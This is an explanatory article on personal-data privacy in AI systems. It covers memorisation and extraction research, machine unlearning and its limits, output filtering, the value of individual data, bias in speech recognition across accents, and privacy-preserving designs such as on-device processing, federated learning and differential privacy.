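A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats a passage as memorised when the model gives it a much higher probability than similar text it has never seen. In an invented example, a chat in the training data ends with a ten-digit phone number, and each digit is one token. A model that has to guess gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, so its chance of producing the whole number is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the model has memorised the number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

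Getting a model to reproduce a passage from its training data is called extraction. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that people with no access to a model's weights could recover hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare or sensitive. Later work found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that appear more often in the training data.

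Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often three recent models reproduce their training data. The models' developers had published all of that data, so the researchers could check every output against it. They took the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from each training collection and had the model continue each one ten times. The models produced the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of cases, mostly for documents with duplicates in the training data.

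Models reproduced even less of their training data when prompted with ordinary sentences from outside it, with only 0.4 to 2.8 percent of replies containing any run of 50 tokens from that data. With no prompt, however, the model OLMo 3 produced such a run 41.4 percent of the time. Most of this was text that many documents share, such as software licences and code. This is only partly reassuring for someone whose message appears once, because 6.6 percent of another model's unprompted outputs contained a long run that appeared only once in its training data.

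These three models had not had the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training makes memorised text harder to extract but doesn't necessarily erase it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers got ChatGPT to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles by training it a little further through a public OpenAI service.

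A model's output can also match a passage by coincidence. Cooper and colleagues had the language model OLMo 2 continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens. It got 7.54 percent of them exactly right when the passages were in its training data and 1.84 percent when they weren't, so luck or predictable wording could explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.02 percent, so a long match is much better evidence that the passage was in the training data. A failed extraction is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised a passage, because a different prompt might have worked. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that language models memorise 0.1 to 10 percent of their training text.

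The closest evidence for voice assistants comes from *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A task bot that books restaurants turns each conversation into a short record with the restaurant's name, the time, the number of people and perhaps a phone number. It is trained to write these records, not to reproduce the customer's sentences, so it doesn't memorise the sentences. The researchers prompted bots to produce records and ranked the results by how likely they were to be real. Among the 100 highest-ranked results, up to 67 percent of individual details and 26 percent of complete records came from the training data. When the researchers supplied part of a record, the best results rose to 100 percent for details and over 70 percent for complete records. The method needs the probabilities behind the bot's output, which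 some companies hide.

These results matter because a booking record can show where someone will be on Friday night. But Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers focus too much on memorisation. In their review of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, 92 percent dealt with memorisation or using cryptography to protect chats. The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted support this argument, because the agents apparently took them from stored training data. Stored chats probably endanger most people's secrets more than the model does.

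### Why nobody can cut the data out

Since every training step is a small calculation, a company might try to record the step that one person's data caused and subtract it later. A model with a single weight shows why this fails. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. One example has a target of 10 and another has a target of 4, and the slope of the error for each example is the weight minus its target.

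- Training on both: 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 10) = 5, then 5 − 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 4.5
- Training on the second only: 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2
- Training on both, then subtracting the first step: 4.5 − 5 = −0.5

The subtraction gives −0.5 instead of 2, because the first example also changed the step that the second one caused. In a large model, each step depends on all the earlier ones in this way, across a huge number of weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that there is no way to find one training example in a model's weights and delete it.

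The reliable alternative is to remove the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. This is often too expensive for the largest models, and thousands of people might ask to have their data removed.

### A definition of forgetting

Retraining also gives researchers their standard for success. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define it formally. Let D be everyone else's data and d the data that one person wants removed. A method achieves unlearning if:

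distribution of models after training on D and d, then unlearning d = distribution of models after training on D alone

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Developers usually feed in the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. Unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the data would, but the result doesn't have to match any particular retrained model.

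This is a strict standard, since the person's data must have no remaining influence. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a model, allows a small influence to remain. The standard is also hard to check from outside, because you can't tell from one set of weights which process produced it, just as you can't tell from one throw whether a die is fair. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that companies publish their unlearning code and that regulators audit it, but customers would still have to rely on someone else to check that the company had run it.

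Even perfect unlearning doesn't guarantee that a model will never produce the information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a chatbot retrained without the dinner guest's remark about Alex's chemotherapy might reveal just as much if three other friends had discussed the treatment with it.

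### Retraining one shard at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to meet the strict standard without retraining everything. They split the training data into equal parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each. They put each question to all the models and take a vote. When someone withdraws a record, only the model trained on that record's shard has to be retrained, because the others were not trained on it.

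The saving depends on how many shards the deletions touch. With 20 shards and randomly placed records, a single deletion means retraining on 5 percent of the data. The chance that one deletion misses a given shard is 19/20, or 0.95, so the chance that K deletions all miss it is 0.95ᴷ. On average, the company must retrain:

20 × (1 − 0.95ᴷ) shards

| Records deleted together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
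|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

A regular chatbot user might have 100 chats scattered at random across the shards. The table shows that if that one person leaves, the company has to make 100 deletions and retrain nearly everything.

The company could instead put all of a user's chats in the same shard, which brings the computation needed back to 5 percent. That works only if the company still knows which chats belong to whom, so the code list that would help it delete a user's stored chats would also help with unlearning.

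Grouping doesn't help much when many people ask for deletion at once. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google research suggesting that people ask to delete roughly one in a million records. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 700 million users asked OpenAI to unlearn their chats, it would have 700 requests, and all 20 shards would need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that the method stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

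More shards would make retraining faster, but each model would then learn from less data. In tests on simple tasks, accuracy fell noticeably beyond 20 shards. With 20 shards, retraining was 4.63 times faster for one simple task and 2.45 times faster for another, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers also saved copies of the weights partway through training, so they could restart from the last copy made before the withdrawn record was used. On ImageNet, a much harder test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points.

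The loss was far smaller when the researchers first trained a model on public data and used shards only for the later training. This might suit a company that trains on public text first and on customers' chats afterwards. But Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can't apply the method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and that it is very expensive for models that generate text or images. Running 20 full-sized models for every reply would take about 20 times as much computing power as running one.

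Bourtoule and colleagues also tried grouping the data of people most likely to ask for deletion, so that fewer shards would need retraining. This lowered accuracy by about one point in their test. They warn that people whom a system serves badly may be more likely to withdraw, and that putting their data in a few small shards could make it serve them even worse.

### Training in reverse

Because exact unlearning is so expensive, most research on large models uses approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights and accept an imperfect result. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs the training rule backwards on the data to be forgotten:

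new weight = old weight + (step size × slope of the error)

Each step now makes the model worse at that data. The process has no natural stopping point, because the error, −ln p, keeps growing as the probability p of the right answer approaches zero. A speech recogniser never trained on the Austin clip would probably transcribe the word correctly most of the time, but one trained in reverse on the clip for too long may be unable to transcribe the word at all.

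Ok, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, show this happening to people's voices. They trained a speech recogniser on recordings of 100 people reading aloud, then tried to make it forget five of them. For comparison, they trained another model without those five. They counted the words each model got wrong, and tested whether an attacker could tell from a model's internal calculations that a speaker's voice had been in its training data. An attacker who scores near 50 on this test is doing little better than guessing.

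| Model | Word errors, forgotten speakers | Detection score, forgotten speakers | Detection score, other training speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Retrained without the five | 11.1% | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.6% | 64.4 | 78.0 |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 9.6% | 52.6 | 74.8 |

Gradient ascent left the recogniser unable to understand the five people and made them easier to detect than before. A customer who asked Amazon to forget her voice and then found that Alexa no longer understood her could reasonably feel punished. Ok and colleagues' own method, which targets the part of the model where traces of individual speakers were clearest, came close to the retrained model, but it made the remaining speakers easier to detect. The experiment also tested forgetting only five people, who read prepared sentences, so its results may not hold for millions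 of customers talking at home.

Approximate unlearning often damages a model's other abilities too. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a model that had memorised private answers and leaked them 49.4 percent of the time. After 15 rounds of gradient ascent, it leaked them 9.7 percent of the time, and its accuracy on other questions fell from 65.3 to 62.1 percent. After 20 rounds, leakage was down to 2.4 percent and accuracy to 53.2 percent. After 25 rounds, the model leaked almost nothing but answered only 37 percent of other questions correctly.

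### Does the data stay forgotten?

TOFU, a common test of unlearning in language models, uses invented facts that a model can't have learned elsewhere. Researchers train a model on the facts, make it unlearn some of them, and run a statistical test that compares it with a model trained without those facts. The unlearned model passes if the test finds no clear difference. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared seven methods on three models. Gradient ascent reduced the models' general usefulness to zero and still failed the test. Only Lizzo and Heck's own method passed, and it kept the models' usefulness close to its original level.

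Lizzo and Heck then tested a model that had unlearned the facts in English. It passed when they asked about the facts in English, Spanish, Italian, or Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when they asked in Hindi script. They argue that privacy tests should also cover rewordings, translations and deliberate attempts to recover the data. They caution that invented facts added late in training may behave differently from real personal details.

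*ShadowBench* (November 2026) found similar problems with indirect questions. Three leading unlearning methods made the model Qwen3 worse at answering direct questions about a person or thing, but on one measure it kept about 90 percent or more of its indirect associations, though on another its accuracy fell from 100 percent to between 58 and 69 percent. A second model, Llama 3, lost far more of its associations, but its accuracy on a basic check of its other abilities fell from 100 percent to about 50 percent or lower.

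Forgotten abilities can also return during later training. Bogen and colleagues cite researchers who made a model unlearn information about biological hazards, then trained it on harmless, unrelated material and found it could answer questions about the hazards again. This is a serious weakness for a company that keeps updating its models, because an update could accidentally undo the unlearning.

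Further training doesn't reliably erase memorised text either. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a version that its developers had trained further, mostly on Danish text. When prompted with the openings of documents from the original training data, the first model reproduced 50 or more consecutive tokens in 13.6 percent of its outputs, and the further-trained version did so in 11.4 percent.

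All these experiments start with an exact list of what to forget, which a real person may not have. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing a work, such as a song or book, when the person asking doesn't know which training passages contain, quote or nearly repeat it. The researchers used search tools to find the passages, but unlearning them didn't suppress the work without affecting other things. Alex would have the same difficulty, because nobody could list every conversation in which friends had mentioned the chemotherapy.

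### Blocking the answer instead

Companies usually have the cheaper option of leaving the model unchanged and filtering its output. An output filter is a program that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks anything that is on a list or that another model judges unacceptable. If a chatbot kept giving out someone's phone number, a filter could block the number that day.

A filter has to contain, or at least recognise, what it blocks. To keep Alex's illness out of replies, the company would need to store Alex's name and some description of the illness, which is the information Alex wanted it to delete. Bogen and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Facebook asked people to upload their own intimate images so that it could recognise and remove copies that others had posted. Someone might also get around a block on a name by describing the person, and a developer who publishes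 a model's weights can't make everyone who downloads them use the filter.

Bogen and colleagues mainly argue that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals. A filter leaves the person's data in the model, and retraining without the data may not stop the model from producing something similar. A company that offers one as proof of the other is misleading people, even if the method works as designed.

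They also acknowledge that suppression is often what people want. A man whose phone number appears in strangers' chats wants it to stop appearing, and probably doesn't care whether a trace remains in the weights. European law has accepted this kind of remedy for search engines. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that Google had to hide certain links from people in Europe who searched for a person's name, without necessarily deleting the underlying information.

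A good filter may therefore be enough to protect a secret, and most people's data will never need one because the model can't reproduce it. But a filter is no use to someone who objects to having helped build the product, such as Sabrina, the reluctant website moderator. Only removing her data from the model could answer that objection.

The most practical way to remove someone's data may be to wait for the next model. AI companies replace their models regularly, and a company that trains a new one from scratch can leave out the data of everyone who has withdrawn. The new model would meet the strict definition of unlearning at little extra cost. For this to work, the company must still be able to find each person's data, and it must not train the new model on the old one's outputs, which could pass on the data's influence. The company should also tell people when it will retire the old model,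 because their withdrawal doesn't fully take effect until then.

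## Does one person's refusal make any difference?

If a company fully honors a customer's request to leave her recordings out of the training data for its next model, the company may know less about her, and the model may behave differently. One effect can occur without the other, so they need to be considered separately.

### What other people reveal

A company can often guess things that a person has not told it. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, give the example of the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. It already knew about the few who had joined its baby shower registry. Its analysts looked for buying habits that set those women apart, then searched for the same habits in other customers' purchases. Target could then guess that a woman was pregnant even if she had stayed off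 the registry.

A few people's choice to disclose something exposes everyone who resembles them, which Barocas and Nissenbaum call the "tyranny of the minority". Each refusal also makes less difference as more people agree. Once a representative sample has consented, a company can learn the pattern from their data and has little reason to ask the rest.

To apply the pattern to someone, though, a company needs data about that person, and Target had every customer's purchases. Someone who turns off training but keeps using a chatbot is in a similar position, because she still sends the company her questions, which it could compare with what it has learned from others. Opting out protects her better if she also tells the chatbot less.

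### A couple's waking times

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of this problem. A company wants to estimate a trait of each person, and different people's traits are correlated. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Take an invented couple. Ana sets her alarm on an Echo, while Ben tells Amazon nothing. Waking times vary around the average with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 60 minutes, and the correlation between partners is 0.8. The best guess about Ben is:

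Ben's time = average + 0.8 × (Ana's time − average)

If Ana wakes 50 minutes later than average, the company guesses that Ben wakes 40 minutes later. Statisticians usually measure the remaining uncertainty as variance, the average squared error:

- Without Ana's data: 60² = 3,600
- With Ana's data: 3,600 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1,296

Ana's alarm has removed 64 percent of the uncertainty about Ben, but the typical error falls by only 40 percent, from 60 minutes to 36.

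The calculation assumes that waking times follow a bell curve (strictly, that the couple's times are jointly normal) and that the company knows both Ana's exact time and the correlation. It could learn the correlation only from other couples in which both partners had shared their data. Noisy data about Ana would reveal less. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone's data contains random noise, and if that noise had the same variance as the waking times, Ana's data would remove only 32 percent of the uncertainty about her partner's time. Most pairs of people have much less in common than a couple. At a correlation of 0.1, exact data on one person removes 1 percent of the uncertainty about the other.

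Once Ana has shared her data, Ben has less left to protect. In the noisy version of the example, his data would remove 50 percent of the uncertainty about him if Ana had shared nothing, but only another 27.5 percent once she has shared hers. If the company offered to buy his data, he would therefore accept about 45 percent less. The same applies to Ana once Ben has shared, so the company can buy data from both for slightly more than it would pay one of them alone. If the correlation is above about 0.85, buying from both is cheaper than buying from one.

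People may then sell their data even when they value their privacy more than the company values the information. If Ana and Ben value privacy equally and the correlation between their data is 0.8, the company can profitably buy from both as long as each values privacy at less than about 2.2 times what the information is worth to the company. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that closing a data market can leave people better off overall, and that competition between companies doesn't solve the problem.

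This result is theoretical, and the researchers did not measure how much real customers reveal about each other. The model also assumes that Ben knows what Ana's data reveals, which is optimistic given how little speaker owners knew about their own recordings. But the result weakens the common argument that people who hand over data for almost nothing must not care about privacy. Some may have concluded, like the speaker owner who "just gave up", that refusing no longer protects much.

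For the same reason, Ana's refusal also helps protect her household. If she stops sharing her alarms, the company loses its best evidence about Ben. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* points out that one person's data can be informative even about people who don't use the service. The protection is weaker if the company has other good evidence about the household.

Refusal works best for facts that can't be predicted from data about other people, such as Ben's phone number or a remark he made during an argument. If he keeps those out of a company's records, and nobody else shares them, they stay private.

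### What one person's recordings are worth

The effect on the model is harder to notice. The most direct way to measure it is to train the model twice, with and without one person's data, and compare the results. But according to *Data Shapley* (2019), this method doesn't divide the credit fairly.

Suppose Ana and Ben each record the name of the same Welsh village, Ynysybwl. A speech recogniser gets 70 percent of requests about the village right without either recording, and 80 percent right with one or both. Removing either recording changes nothing because the other is still there. The test therefore gives each recording a value of zero, even though together they raise accuracy by ten percentage points.

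The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which people could have joined. If Ana joins first, she adds ten points and Ben adds none. If Ben joins first, he adds the ten. Each gets the average, five points, and the two shares add up to the full ten.

Calculating each person's contribution exactly requires the performance of a model trained on every possible group of people, which is easy with two people, but 20 people can form about a million groups. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) introduces faster approximations because the exact calculation often takes exponential time. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating from the finished model how its weights would have shifted if one example had counted slightly less. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution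 in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have proposed ways to apply influence functions to smaller language models, but there are doubts about how well they work and what they measure. Nobody can yet reliably tell a ChatGPT user how much her conversations contributed.

There is better evidence about how the contribution shrinks as the training set grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, trained small models on sets of different sizes, with and without particular examples. In one experiment they followed 1,000 film reviews as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 reviews. The average contribution of each review closely followed a simple rule:

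contribution ≈ c ÷ kᵃ

Here k is the number of examples in the training set, and c and a depend on the review. The exponent a was mostly between 1 and 1.5, so making the training set ten times larger usually cut a review's contribution to between a tenth and about a thirtieth of what it had been. Some examples made the model worse, and some kept their value better than others as the set grew.

These models were tiny by current standards, so applying the rule to a voice assistant is speculative, but it gives a sense of scale. A recogniser whose avoidable error is 1 ÷ √k, where k is the number of recordings it has trained on, would have an exponent of 1.5. An average Echo household makes about 2,880 recordings a year, going by the figures in the Alexa lawsuit. If the company trains on 100 million recordings and this household withdraws its 2,880, the recogniser would make about one extra mistake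 in every 700 million words.

Customers wouldn't notice if one person's data were left out of a model's training. Developers can even limit each person's effect on the model with differential privacy. But leaving out one record can still stop a model from memorising someone's phone number, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure.

### When there are few voices like yours

One person's refusal makes more difference if the company has few recordings of people who speak like them. Suppose the recogniser has only 10,000 recordings in a particular dialect and learns nothing useful about it from other speech. If one household withdraws its 2,880 recordings, speakers of that dialect get one extra mistake in about every 540 words. The real effect would be smaller, because dialects share most of their sounds and the recogniser would learn from other speech, but a recording still matters more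 when there are fewer similar ones.

Researchers measure these mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the system writes "set a time for ten minutes", the rate is one in six, or 17 percent.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong, which could make a transcript unusable, in 23 percent of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6 percent of those from white speakers.

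The researchers then looked for the cause. The systems' vocabularies covered about 98 to 99 percent of the words that either group used, so unfamiliar words couldn't explain the gap. They also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in exactly the same words:

| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
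| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Since the words were identical, the difference had to come from how the systems handled the sound. Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. But the white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region might explain part of the gap.

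*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that avoids that weakness because all its speakers came from Washington State. Across four commercial systems, error rates averaged 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. Amazon's gap was only two points, and IBM's system did equally badly for both groups. But the study had only four speakers in each group, they read word lists, and the researchers ran the tests in 2022.

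Newer systems haven't reliably closed such gaps for speakers with less common accents, many of whom learned English as a second language. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems handled worst in each set. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest systems. One reason may be that developers seldom check for these gaps. Only 12 of the 61 tests that developers reported for these systems took any account of accent diversity.

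In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied particular features of speech in recordings of 223 African American speakers, such as the dropped verb in "She happy" and the shortened ending that turns "test" into "tes'". Larger or better-trained versions of a speech recognition model made fewer mistakes overall but didn't consistently handle these features better. Mojarad and Tang recommend training that targets such features, because adding more speech may not be enough. They also cite a study of Irish in which a system still performed worse on some dialects after researchers balanced its training data across them.

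### Contribute or be misheard

Under-represented groups therefore have to choose between withholding their speech, which may mean that systems continue to mishear them, and giving up privacy to companies that have served them badly, with no guarantee of better results. Koenecke and colleagues warned that the errors could harm people when employers use speech recognition to assess job interviews or courts use it to transcribe proceedings. Someone who refuses to supply data may have no way to refuse those uses.

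The choice is less stark for an individual than for the group. African American English is rare in training data even though millions of people speak it. One woman in Detroit barely changes how well Alexa understands her by opting in or out. Trading data for better recognition makes sense only if many people do it, and then those who refuse benefit too.

Even if companies collect everyone's recordings by default, they may not get the speech they need. Researchers at Howard University, a historically Black university, worked with Google to collect 600 hours of African American English. They found that natural examples were scarce in existing speech data because Black users had learned to change their voices so that speech recognition systems would understand them. A company that trains on these users' ordinary requests would therefore learn mostly from altered speech.

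Howard's project instead held events in several cities where participants could ask about data privacy, then invited them to record themselves over three weeks. Howard owns the dataset and decides who may license it, and initially offered it only to historically Black colleges and universities. Google may also use it to improve its products. This arrangement gives the community more influence than a setting in an app would.

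*The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for isiXhosa, a South African language with only about 61 hours of publicly available speech data. Its licence allows broad research access, sets terms for commercial use and leaves the community in charge of the recordings. Other groups may be more open to helping than companies assume. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), people who stutter said they were very willing to donate recordings, while researchers relied heavily on synthetic speech.

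### Refusing anyway

A refusal can matter as a right even if it has no measurable effect. A patient may decline to let researchers use her blood sample, even if the study would reach the same conclusion without it, because whether to take part is her decision. Sabrina, the reluctant website moderator, objected for the same kind of reason.

Companies can reply that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would have a working speech recogniser. That is a fair reason to encourage people to contribute, but a weak reason to stop any particular person from refusing. If one household's recordings change one word in 700 million, the company loses almost nothing by leaving them out. Its main burdens are keeping track of whose data is whose and honouring refusals that come after training, and it can reduce both by asking before it collects anything.

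A right to refuse doesn't protect people enough on its own, however. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare data collection with medicine, where patients see a consent form only after experts have judged the treatment or study worthwhile and its risks reasonable. Consent is an extra safeguard there, but in data collection it has often been the only one. They argue that society must also decide which choices companies may legitimately offer people. Companies arguably shouldn't be allowed to make people choose between handing over recordings of their voices and continuing to be misheard.

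## Can products be designed so that users keep control?

A company that never receives a recording can't show it to a reviewer, lose it or train on it. How engineers build an assistant therefore partly determines whether customers have to choose between privacy and an assistant that works. Engineers can process requests on the customer's device, or let the device do the training and send back only the result. They can also limit how much a model learns from any one record, or confine each contributor's influence to a removable part of the model.

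### Processing on the device

In June 2026, Apple announced two language models that run on its devices and three that run on servers. The smaller device model has 3 billion weights. The larger has 20 billion, which would fill 10 gigabytes of a phone's working memory at four bits per weight, a common compressed size. Apple instead keeps it in the slower storage that holds photos and apps. For each request, the phone loads only the 1 to 4 billion weights that suit the task, or 0.5 to 2 gigabytes.

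The larger model handles dictation, speech and images, but it runs only on Apple's most capable devices. In Apple's tests, people preferred its dictation 44.7 percent of the time and the previous system's 17.6 percent of the time. Apple says it trained the models on public and licensed material, dedicated studies and synthetic data, without using its customers' private data or interactions. This weakens the argument that good speech recognition needs recordings from people who never volunteered. But Apple compared the system only with its own predecessor and did not report results by accent.

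Apple's promise sets it apart from the six companies King and colleagues studied, which appear to train on chats by default. But the promise covers only Apple's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI features. In 2019, Apple was still using computer-generated transcripts of everyone's Siri requests, and the announcement doesn't address that practice.

Apple also built the new models with Google. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, the server models are Apple's own, but Apple refined them with data from Google's most advanced models. In MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says that no Gemini client code runs on iPhones and that Siri uses nothing from Google Assistant. So a Siri request doesn't go to Google's chatbot. But a model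 refined with Gemini's output could inherit some influence from the chats of Gemini users, and Apple has made no promise to those people.

On-device processing gives people who use an assistant a free choice about their data, because they get the feature without handing any over. Withdrawal is also simple when the only copy is on the phone. Bystanders benefit too, because an accidental recording of a dinner guest would stay in the host's home. Customers can partly check the claim that data is processed on the device by switching the phone to airplane mode and seeing whether dictation still works. If it does, the phone can do the job alone, but it might still send data once it reconnects.

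Customers have no say in what the software is for or whether the company keeps offering it. Amazon, for example, withdrew local processing from its Echo speakers. Apple still sends its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, to servers.

### Sending updates instead of recordings

Federated learning lets a company train on data that stays on people's devices. The company sends its current model to many phones, and each phone trains it briefly on its owner's data. The phone then sends back only the changes to the weights, called an update. The company averages the updates, applies the result to its model and starts another round. Google began testing this in 2017 to improve the suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

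A voice assistant could work the same way. If a phone transcribes "Boston" and its owner corrects the word to "Austin", the phone could train on the correction without a reviewer hearing the clip.

An update can still reveal the data behind it, however. Take an invented model that predicts something from the number of hours a person slept, x, using two weights, w and b:

prediction = w × x + b

If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, the slopes are:

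- Slope for w = (prediction − right answer) × x
- Slope for b = prediction − right answer

Suppose the person slept five hours and the prediction was 2 too high. The slopes are then 10 and 2. The company can work out both from the update and divide 10 by 2 to get 5, the private number. Real models have far more weights, and one update usually blends many examples, so recovering the data is harder. But Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) note in *FlexOlmo* that federated learning remains susceptible to privacy attacks. Encryption can help by letting the company add up many people's updates without reading any single one.

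The method also requires a lot of data transfer for large models. At two bytes per weight, an update to all 3 billion weights of Apple's smaller model would be 6 gigabytes, and each phone would have to send one in every training round it joined. Shi and colleagues say that developers have rarely used federated learning for language models because synchronizing the participants adds a lot of overhead and the results are worse.

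Federated learning solves the problem of forgotten copies, because deleting the recording from the phone deletes the only copy. It doesn't make withdrawal fully effective, because the company can't simply subtract an old update from the finished model. It might also weaken free choice if a company decides that it doesn't need to ask permission when the recordings never leave the phone.

Users also gain no say in what the system is for, because the company chooses the model, the training task and the product. It could use the same method to learn which tones of voice suggest that someone will accept a higher price. Phone owners would have helped build that system even though nobody had listened to them speak.

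### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training, whether the training happens on phones or in a data centre. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training process, which involves chance, and d and d′ are two datasets that differ in one record. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reproduce a particular phone number. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ (delta). A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and if ε and δ were both zero, the record would make no difference.

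If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without someone's chat has a one-in-a-million chance of reproducing their phone number, a model trained with it has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million. The same limit applies to guesses about whether a record was in the training data. Someone who starts with even odds can become at most about 88 percent sure by studying the model, since 7.4 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 0.88.

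Developers usually meet the limit by changing the training rule. The software shrinks the slopes from any example that exceed a fixed size, then adds random noise to their total:

new weight = old weight − step size × (sum of limited slopes + noise) ÷ batch size

Private training shrinks the gradients to limit how much any one example can change the model, then adds noise that hides much of the remaining influence. Larger batches dilute the noise, so private training needs very large ones.

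### What VaultGemma cost

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google released in September 2025, shows how much computing this protection can require. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it from scratch on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier Google model. They set ε at 2 and δ at about one in nine billion. Each batch contained about 518,000 passages, and the training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

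The researchers compared VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of similar size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The table gives scores out of 100:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, without differential privacy | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing the likeliest ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

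Google concluded that its privately trained model, VaultGemma, was only about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier, but it found no memorisation. When the researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. The ordinary Gemma models all reproduced some of these passages.

Private training can also make a model's statements less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, further trained an existing model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. They had each version write articles and used software to check the claims against Wikipedia. On AI topics the original model could barely have encountered, 37.7 percent of claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8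 percent at an ε of 16, and 31.6 percent at an ε of 8. The original model scored 32.9 percent, so training at the stricter setting did not clearly improve accuracy.

These differences are small, and the one at an ε of 16 was not statistically significant on the AI topics. Human reviewers checking a sample of 30 topics also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned the fact only if it appeared several times, and under stricter privacy settings the model did not learn it even at the highest frequency tested.

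This is what a customer would want for a phone number, but it could be bad for people with uncommon accents. If only a few recordings contain a particular pronunciation, the noise that hides their speakers could also stop the model from learning the pronunciation. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test speech, but the risk is plausible, and it is serious for people whom voice assistants already mishear.

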